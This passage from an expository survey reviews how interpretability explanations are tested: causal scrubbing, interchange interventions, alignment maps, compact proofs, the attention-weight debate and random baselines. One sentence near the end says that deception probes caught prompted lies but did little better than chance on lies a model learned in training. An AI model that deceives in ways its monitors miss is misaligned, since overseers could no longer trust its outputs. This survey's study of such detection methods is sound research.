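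Causal scrubbing and interchange interventions can both accept a false explanation when input variables are correlated. If x1 always equals x2 in the data, the claim that h1 carries x1 and the output equals x1 also has an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%.

### When the translation is too flexible

Because a network may spread a variable over many units, DAS uses an *alignment map*, a reversible function that rewrites a layer's activations as new variables. The researcher swaps one of these variables and converts the result back into activations. DAS normally uses rotations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if any reversible function is allowed, any algorithm for a task fits any network that meets certain conditions.

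The theorem has five assumptions. The possible inputs must be countable, as texts and digital images are. Different inputs must produce different activations in every layer. Every layer must have activations that lead to each possible output. The network must have room for the algorithm's steps in the right order, with one spare unit in each layer. The network must also solve the task.

The example network shows how such a map works. Consider an algorithm that first computes v, which is 1 if exactly one of "x1 and x2" and x3 is 1. The algorithm then outputs 1 if exactly one of v and x3 is 1. The second step undoes the first, so the output is always "x1 and x2". As a description of the network this is absurd, because x3 plays no part in its output. But the following map makes it fit:

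| Activations (h1, h2) | New variables (v, x3) |
|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| (0.5, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (0.5, 1) | (0, 1) |

If the base is (1, 1, 1) and the source is (1, 1, 0), the base translates to (0, 1), and v is 1 for the source. Replacing the base's v with the source's gives (1, 1), which translates back to the activations (0, 1), so the output is 0, as the algorithm predicts. The algorithm's predictions are also correct for every other pair of inputs, so the interchange intervention accuracy is 100%, but the map does the scrambling and unscrambling.

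Sutter and colleagues found similar results in practice. On the task with Mary and John, a sufficiently complex map gave 100% accuracy for language models with random weights, which can't do the task. The problem can therefore arise without the fifth assumption. For a model with 410 million parameters, simpler maps became sufficient as training went on, and a linear map came close to a perfect fit only once the model was fully trained.

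The theorem proves only that a suitable map exists, not that anyone can learn it from limited data. Sutter and colleagues describe the map in their proof as a form of extreme overfitting. Their learned maps worked on new sentences but failed on names that had not appeared in training, so testing on new names is a useful safeguard.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept that an unrestricted map can show that a network implements an algorithm in a minimal sense, because it lets someone control the network as the algorithm predicts. But they argue that not every such result is a good explanation. A good explanation should also help predict what the network will do on new inputs, and a map unrelated to how the network works is unlikely to do so.

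Another reply is to allow only linear maps, but Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that this isn't always enough. They tested the hypothesis that Llama 3.1 8B stores whether to carry a one when it adds two-digit numbers. If it does, replacing the stored value for "27 and 64" with the one from "18 and 11" should change the answer from 91 to 81. Maps limited to rotations could not produce this change reliably, but adding a linear transformation of just two dimensions did.

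But those two dimensions seem to play little part in normal addition. Removing them lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% after removing random dimensions. The map had connected a direction that separated sums that need a carry from sums that don't with another direction, at right angles to it, that changed the model's answer by 10. The same technique could also make the carry information change the answer by amounts other than 10, which is hard to reconcile with a real carrying mechanism.

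This resembles the illusion that Makelov and colleagues found in GPT-2, except that neither direction has to be disconnected from the output. The result means that successful control through a learned map is weak evidence of a mechanism unless removing the supposed variable also harms the model's performance. The model could still have a real carry variable elsewhere, perhaps in a nonlinear form.

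### Stricter versions of the test

The simplest way to fix cancellation is to compare losses on individual inputs. In the example where the network adds 2 to a sum, scrubbing changes the error by 2 in half the cases, even though the average stays the same. Comparing the network's outputs before and after scrubbing would be even stricter.

In the comments on *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, one of the method's developers objected that such comparisons would penalise an explanation for not accounting for random noise. Another commenter replied that a circuit with no effect on the average loss in one dataset may be crucial in another. The objection is fair if the aim is only to explain an average, but the reply seems stronger if the aim is to predict how the network will behave on new inputs.

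A second repair is to let someone else try to refute the hypothesis by adding claims to it. The combined hypothesis permits only the swaps that both sets of claims permit. If the result changes a lot, the original hypothesis left out something important. In the guessing game, someone could add the claim that the network answers "I don't know" in hard rounds. This forbids swaps between easy and hard rounds, and the average falls from 2.625 points to the true 0.25.

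Adding claims doesn't solve every case of cancellation. In the sum example, causal scrubbing draws replacements that keep −1 and 1 equally common, so the average error stays at 2 no matter what claims we add about the last number. Choosing the most damaging permitted swap does work here, because always using 1 as the replacement raises the average error to 3. But a worst case gives less information about how wrong a hypothesis is. Neither approach helps when a hypothesis permits no swaps.

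More varied data help when features are correlated. Adding inputs where x1 and x2 differ lowers the score of the hypothesis "h1 carries x1 alone" from 100% to one third. But a researcher has to suspect that two features are confounded before looking for examples that separate them.

### Compact proofs

Researchers can also use an explanation to prove a minimum level of performance, instead of measuring the loss after random swaps. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) does this by assuming that everything the explanation leaves out takes the values that would hurt the network most. A poor explanation still gives a valid guarantee, but usually a weak one.

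The false explanation that passed causal scrubbing does badly when we use it to prove the example network's accuracy on data where x1 equals x2. We have to assume the worst about x2 because the proof uses only x1. When x1 is 1, the worst value of x2 is 0, which makes the output wrong. We can therefore guarantee only 50% accuracy, although the real accuracy is 100%.

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each had one attention head and no MLPs. The head gives about 3.4 times as much weight to a number as to the next smaller one, and copies what it attends to. The researchers used different amounts of this explanation to prove lower bounds on accuracy:

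| Method of proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Approximate number of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 99.9% | 140 trillion |
| Separate the network's paths and check a smaller set of inputs | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Use more of the explanation | 70.2% | 2 million |
| The same, with a cruder way of bounding sums | 34.9% | 2 million |

The first proof gives the exact accuracy but requires no understanding, so a tight bound is evidence of a good explanation only if the proof is also short. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as a way to evaluate the accuracy and simplicity of any mechanistic explanation. In the experiments, proofs that used more of the explanation were generally shorter. When a proof simplified the head's attention to a single pattern, the bounds tended to be tighter for networks whose attention was closer to that pattern.

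But a weak guarantee doesn't always mean that the explanation is wrong. The last two rows of the table concern the same networks and differ only in one step of the mathematics. Small unexplained errors can also weaken a guarantee, because a proof has to allow for the worst way they could combine. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of the matrices behind the head's attention separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual one, and the guarantee became useless. They expect that larger networks may often have this problem, since there may be no short explanation of why small errors in different layers don't add up. Assuming typical errors instead of the worst ones might solve this, but the result would no longer be a guarantee.

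## What should count as a faithful explanation

Researchers broadly agree that a faithful explanation matches how the model produces its output, but they disagree about what a match requires, and some doubt that faithfulness should be the goal. Causal scrubbing, interchange interventions and compact proofs can lead to different conclusions about the same explanation.

### Assumptions behind the tests

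Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people can't judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge wouldn't need the explanation. They also advise against scoring explanations by human-labelled right answers, which reflect what a model should do more than what it does. That leaves indirect tests. In their 2020 survey of these tests, they identified three underlying assumptions.

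The *model assumption* is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Researchers who rely on it reject any method that gives different explanations for two models with the same outputs. The *prediction assumption* is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. It underlies tests that change an input slightly and check that the explanation stays the same. The *linearity assumption*, which deletion tests rely on, is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each contributes independently.

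Jacovi and Goldberg leave open whether these assumptions are true, but all three fail in the example network. Replacing h1 with a unit that computes x1·x2/2 would change the reasoning but none of the eight outputs. If the inputs could take values between 0 and 1, raising x1 + x2 from 1.49 to 1.51 would switch h1 on but hardly change the output. And x1 and x2 don't contribute independently, because neither can raise the output without the other. A method can therefore fail one of these tests and still describe the network correctly.

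Researchers had mostly used the tests to find counterexamples to a method's faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg call this unproductive because explanations simplify the model's reasoning, so they expect any method to be wrong on some inputs. They propose measuring *how* faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular group of inputs. A method might be faithful enough for classifying film reviews but not for answering questions.

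Their argument goes a little too far, since a simplification can omit something and still be correct. "The output depends only on h1, which carries 'x1 and x2'" omits h2 but is correct for all eight inputs. Explanations of large networks are rarely that good, though, and a yes-or-no standard would reject nearly all of them.

### The dispute over attention weights

Before transformers became standard, many text classifiers combined a recurrent network, which reads a text word by word, with a single attention layer. The recurrent network produces a list of numbers for each word, called its hidden state. The attention layer gives each word a weight, with all the weights adding up to 1, and the prediction depends on the weighted average of the hidden states. People often displayed the weights as a heat map and took the brightest words to be the reasons for the prediction.

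Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention explained a model's predictions, it should agree with other measures of importance, and different attention weights should lead to different predictions. They found only weak agreement. The rank correlation between attention and gradients averaged 0.37 for film reviews and about 0.1 for posts about hockey or baseball. It rose to around 0.65 for a simple model that processed each word separately. In a recurrent network, each hidden state also reflects other words in the text, so the attention given to a word's position is not simply attention to that word.

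Jain and Wallace then altered the attention weights of trained models, one text at a time, and left everything else unchanged. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste", but the model's output stayed at 0.01 with other weights that highlighted "was". They argued that the two words can't both be responsible, so it is misleading to highlight either. There were exceptions. When a model had correctly found signs of diabetes in a hospital record, changing its attention usually did change the prediction, perhaps because a few words were decisive.

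Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's correlations but disputed what the altered weights showed. Many different weights can give the same weighted average. If three words contribute 1, 2 and 3, then weights of (0, 1, 0) and (½, 0, ½) both give 2, and longer texts allow many more alternatives. The film reviews averaged 179 words. But a trained model computes one set of weights for each text, and Jain and Wallace had not shown that any trained model would produce the alternatives. Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that attention could be one explanation of a prediction without being the only one.

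Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained new models to imitate the original's predictions while using different attention weights:

loss = TVD(ŷ_new, ŷ_original) − λ × KL(α_new ‖ α_original)

TVD measures the difference between the two models' predictions ŷ, KL measures the difference between their attention weights α, and λ controls how much the second difference counts. For film reviews, one new model was as accurate as the original, and its predictions differed by an average of 1.4 percentage points. Their attention weights were 0.405 apart, out of a maximum of 0.69. So alternative attention weights exist, though they are less extreme than the ones Jain and Wallace found by treating each text separately.

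In another test, Wiegreffe and Pinter gave the attention weights to a simpler network that processes each word separately. The table shows the simpler network's F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1.

| Source of the attention weights | Film reviews | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.863 | 0.404 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.888 | 0.699 |
| Original recurrent model | 0.905 | 0.753 |
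| Recurrent model trained to use different attention | 0.700 | 0.503 |

The original weights were the most helpful on these datasets, so they are not arbitrary. But on one of the other two datasets, the alternative weights worked just as well. Attention also made little difference on some tasks. For example, giving every word equal weight lowered a news classifier's score only from 0.964 to 0.960, so its attention weights can't explain much.

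Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that whether attention weights explain a prediction depends on the definition of explanation. If an explanation must be the one true account of how a model connects its input to its prediction, the existence of different weights that yield the same prediction is a reason for caution. It is not an objection if the explanation only has to be plausible.

According to Jacovi and Goldberg, Jain and Wallace's argument relies on the prediction assumption and Wiegreffe and Pinter's mostly on the model assumption. Neither experiment settles whether the words that received the most attention caused the prediction. A second model with different attention may work differently from the first, and weights that help another network may only show which words are informative. Zhou and colleagues ran a more direct test with planted articles and found that attention barely favoured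 the only words that mattered. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) cites later work arguing that the value of attention as an explanation depends heavily on the task.

### Faithfulness as approximate abstraction

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) gives a more exact definition. It treats the network and the explanation as two causal models, each a set of variables with a rule for computing every variable from others. An alignment pairs each variable in the explanation with a group of units in the network and translates the units' activations into values of that variable. A researcher can then either intervene on the network and translate the result, or translate the intervention and apply it to the explanation. The explanation is exactly faithful if both procedures always give the same result.

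Geiger and colleagues use the example of a task with two pairs of shapes, where the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The obvious algorithm checks each pair and then compares the two results. They built a network by hand in which four hidden units carry the result for the first pair and four others carry the result for the second. There are 81 possible inputs, so there are 81³, or 531,441, ways to run one input while taking the two intermediate results from two others. The network and the algorithm agree in every case. Looking at the weights of a network trained on the same task doesn't reveal the algorithm, but distributed alignment search can find a rotation of the network's activations under which the same algorithm fits.

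When the fit is imperfect, they measure it as

faithfulness = S[Sim(translated network result, explanation's result)], for interventions drawn from P

Sim measures how similar the two results are, P is the probability of each intervention, and S summarises the similarities, for example by taking their average. Interchange intervention accuracy is the case where Sim is 1 if the outputs match and 0 if they don't, and S is the average.

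This definition requires more than matching outputs. LIME, by contrast, gives the same explanation for any two networks with the same outputs, however different they are inside.

Geiger and colleagues let the user choose Sim, P and S, since some inputs may need a perfect explanation for safety reasons while others matter less. This is sensible, but it makes the scores hard to interpret. For example, one false explanation of the example network is that h1 carries x1 and the network outputs x1. If we swap h1 between all pairs of the eight inputs, this explanation predicts the output correctly 75% of the time. If we swap in only activations from inputs where x1 is 1, the figure is 50%. If S is the worst case instead of the average, the score is 0. The claim that the network always outputs 0 would also score 75% on the first measure. A score of 75% therefore means little unless we also know the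 choices of Sim, P and S and what a useless explanation would score.

### Matching claims to evidence

Joshi and colleagues want researchers, when they state a conclusion, to specify the quantity they are estimating (the *estimand*), the interventions they allow, and the set of explanations that their evidence can't tell apart (the *equivalence class*). As an analogy, they describe two iron filings, one of them magnetised. You need a magnet to tell which one it is, because looking at the filings or weighing them won't show you.

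When x1 always equals x2 in the example network's data, three claims belong to the same equivalence class: that h1 carries x1, that it carries x2, and that it carries "x1 and x2". Some quantities are still *identifiable*, meaning that the evidence fixes their value even though it leaves several explanations open. For example, the effect of x3 on the output is zero under all three claims.

Joshi and colleagues classify claims using a three-level ladder introduced by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The table applies the ladder to a model that refuses harmful requests.

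| Level | Question | Wording at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Do the activations predict whether the model refuses? | "correlates with", "is decodable from" |
| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often it refuses? | "causally affects", "mediates" |
| Counterfactual | On this prompt, where the model complied, what change would have made it refuse? | "encodes", "computes", "the circuit" |

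Evidence from one level doesn't support a claim at a higher level. Answering a counterfactual question requires inferring everything that determined the original run, changing one thing, and working out the result with the rest held fixed. Joshi and colleagues argue that activation patching does only the second step.

That seems too strict for claims about the activations themselves. Researchers can rerun a network with the same input and weights, whereas doctors can't treat the same patient twice from the same starting point. If we run the example network on (1, 1, 0) and set h1 to 0, we see what the output would have been. The problem is real for a claim such as "the model would have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful", because someone has to decide which activations would then have been different.

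Joshi and colleagues also ran a pilot study of how often the wording of claims goes beyond the evidence. Claude Opus 4.5 extracted 186 claims from 50 papers about the insides of models, and assigned one level to the method behind each claim and another to its wording. Seven language models, including Claude, then repeated the classification. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.66 for methods and 0.56 for wording. Of 43 claims checked against the original papers, 84% needed no correction.

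Of the 185 usable claims, 53.5% were worded at a higher level than their method. The gap was one level for 41.1% of claims and two levels for 12.4%. For example, saying that a model "encodes" something on the basis of a probe is a two-level gap. Gaps were as common in the body of a paper as in the abstract. On average, papers that looked for circuits had a gap in 64% of their claims, compared with 35% for applied papers.

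These figures depend on treating "encodes" and "the circuit" as counterfactual claims. As Joshi and colleagues acknowledge, many researchers use "encodes" to mean only "is decodable from", and "the circuit" can mean just the one they found. Reclassifying the claims whose gap rests only on these conventions lowers the figure to 47.0%. They also counted hedged claims at full strength, so the study measures how easily readers could take a claim too strongly, not how many findings are wrong.

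Causal scrubbing shows how hard the classification is. The study's coding guide lists it as a counterfactual method, but another part of the paper lists it among methods that provide interventional evidence. The interventional label seems right, because causal scrubbing measures the average effect of swapping activations, and false hypotheses can pass it.

### Several explanations for one network

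Even with unlimited interventions, more than one explanation may remain. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. One had two hidden layers of three units each and computed "exclusive or" perfectly. A network could compute this as "x1 or x2, but not both" or as "x1 without x2, or x2 without x1". Both methods give the same answers through different intermediate steps.

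The researchers tried both of the usual strategies for explaining a network. In the first, they looked for circuits and found many that reproduced the network's outputs without error, each with several valid interpretations as a series of logical steps. In the second, they started from an algorithm and looked for units that carried its intermediate values. They tested only two algorithms this way, but both had perfect interchange intervention accuracy, and each fit in several different places in the network.

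Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible only if they share the same aim and simplify the network in the same way, but differ in the algorithm or in where the network carries it out. The incompatible explanations they found therefore don't just describe the same process in more or less detail. They also searched sets of ordinary units, so their result doesn't depend on the flexible learned maps that Sutter and colleagues criticised.

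Méloux and colleagues are open to accepting several explanations, provided that each helps to predict or control the network. People who want a single explanation could adopt stricter criteria or require it to pass several different kinds of test. The experiments show that a perfect score on one of the current criteria is not enough to call an explanation *the* mechanism. This doesn't mean that every explanation with a perfect score is false, because the network may really contain two circuits that each reproduce the output.

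### Random baselines

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that appeared to respond to the people's emotions, because the analysis made many comparisons without correcting for their number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar result for a BERT model with random weights. A probe could still predict to some extent whether film reviews were positive.

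The paper's remedy is to make comparison with a randomly weighted network, already used for saliency maps and probes, a standard test for every method. For probing, this comparison removed some false findings and made the remaining effects much smaller. Researchers can also randomise only one block of layers to test whether a finding depends on that block, or compare the trained network with a copy saved partway through training.

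*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* itself calls the comparison with random networks a low bar. In the example network, a probe's perfect accuracy on x3 would pass this test even though the network does not use x3, because a probe could not match that accuracy in many networks with random weights.

A baseline also doesn't help to choose between several explanations that all beat it. The paper attributes this problem to two causes. With probes and saliency maps, many explanations often fit the same data, and allowing only simple ones helps. With interventions, a network may contain several pathways that are each sufficient to produce the output, so more targeted interventions are needed, such as disabling two pathways at once.

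### Judging explanations by their uses

If several explanations fit equally well, one could choose the most useful. In 2025, Neel Nanda and others on Google DeepMind's interpretability team proposed a similar, pragmatic approach. Joshi and colleagues describe it as choosing measurable tasks where success would bring researchers closer to their ultimate goal, and judging methods by their results on those tasks. Barez and colleagues contrast this with "ambitious" interpretability, which aims to understand the mechanism completely.

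This approach makes failure easy to recognise. A sparse autoencoder may reproduce a layer's activations accurately, and its features may have convincing descriptions, without anyone knowing whether the model uses those features. It is much easier to agree that a lie detector has failed if it misses half the lies. Shlegeris also believes that fully faithful explanations of large models are infeasible. If he is right, insisting on them would mean rejecting explanations that are already useful, such as the bracket circuit that let OpenAI's researchers predict their model's mistakes.

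Jacovi and Goldberg warn that an explanation's usefulness is not evidence of its faithfulness. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would find the highlighted words more convincing, so they would trust the model more when it was right and make better decisions. But the highlights would have nothing to do with the model's reasoning. A pragmatist could accept all this and reply that the explanations were meant to improve decisions.

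The more serious objection is that success on a task may not carry over to new conditions. Joshi and colleagues argue that it carries over reliably only if the evidence rules out explanations that work on the chosen task but fail at the real goal. They cite edits to a model's knowledge that stop working when someone rephrases the question, and probes on sparse autoencoder features that fail when the data change. The deception probes had the same problem, since they caught lies a prompt had asked for but did little better than chance on lies learned in training.

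Pragmatists can respond by testing their methods under more varied conditions. Identifiability theorems offer no certainty either, because they depend on assumptions about the data, and Joshi and colleagues accept that these may not hold once a model is in use. If people can sample the conditions of use in advance, as with a spam filter, good performance on a task is probably enough, but it is much weaker evidence about untested conditions.

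The example network shows how an explanation can fail in this way. Someone who knew only its eight rows could say that the network multiplies x1 by x2, and would predict all eight outputs correctly. But for the input (0.6, 0.6, 0), this explanation predicts 0.36, while the real output is 0 because the sum inside h1 is −0.3.
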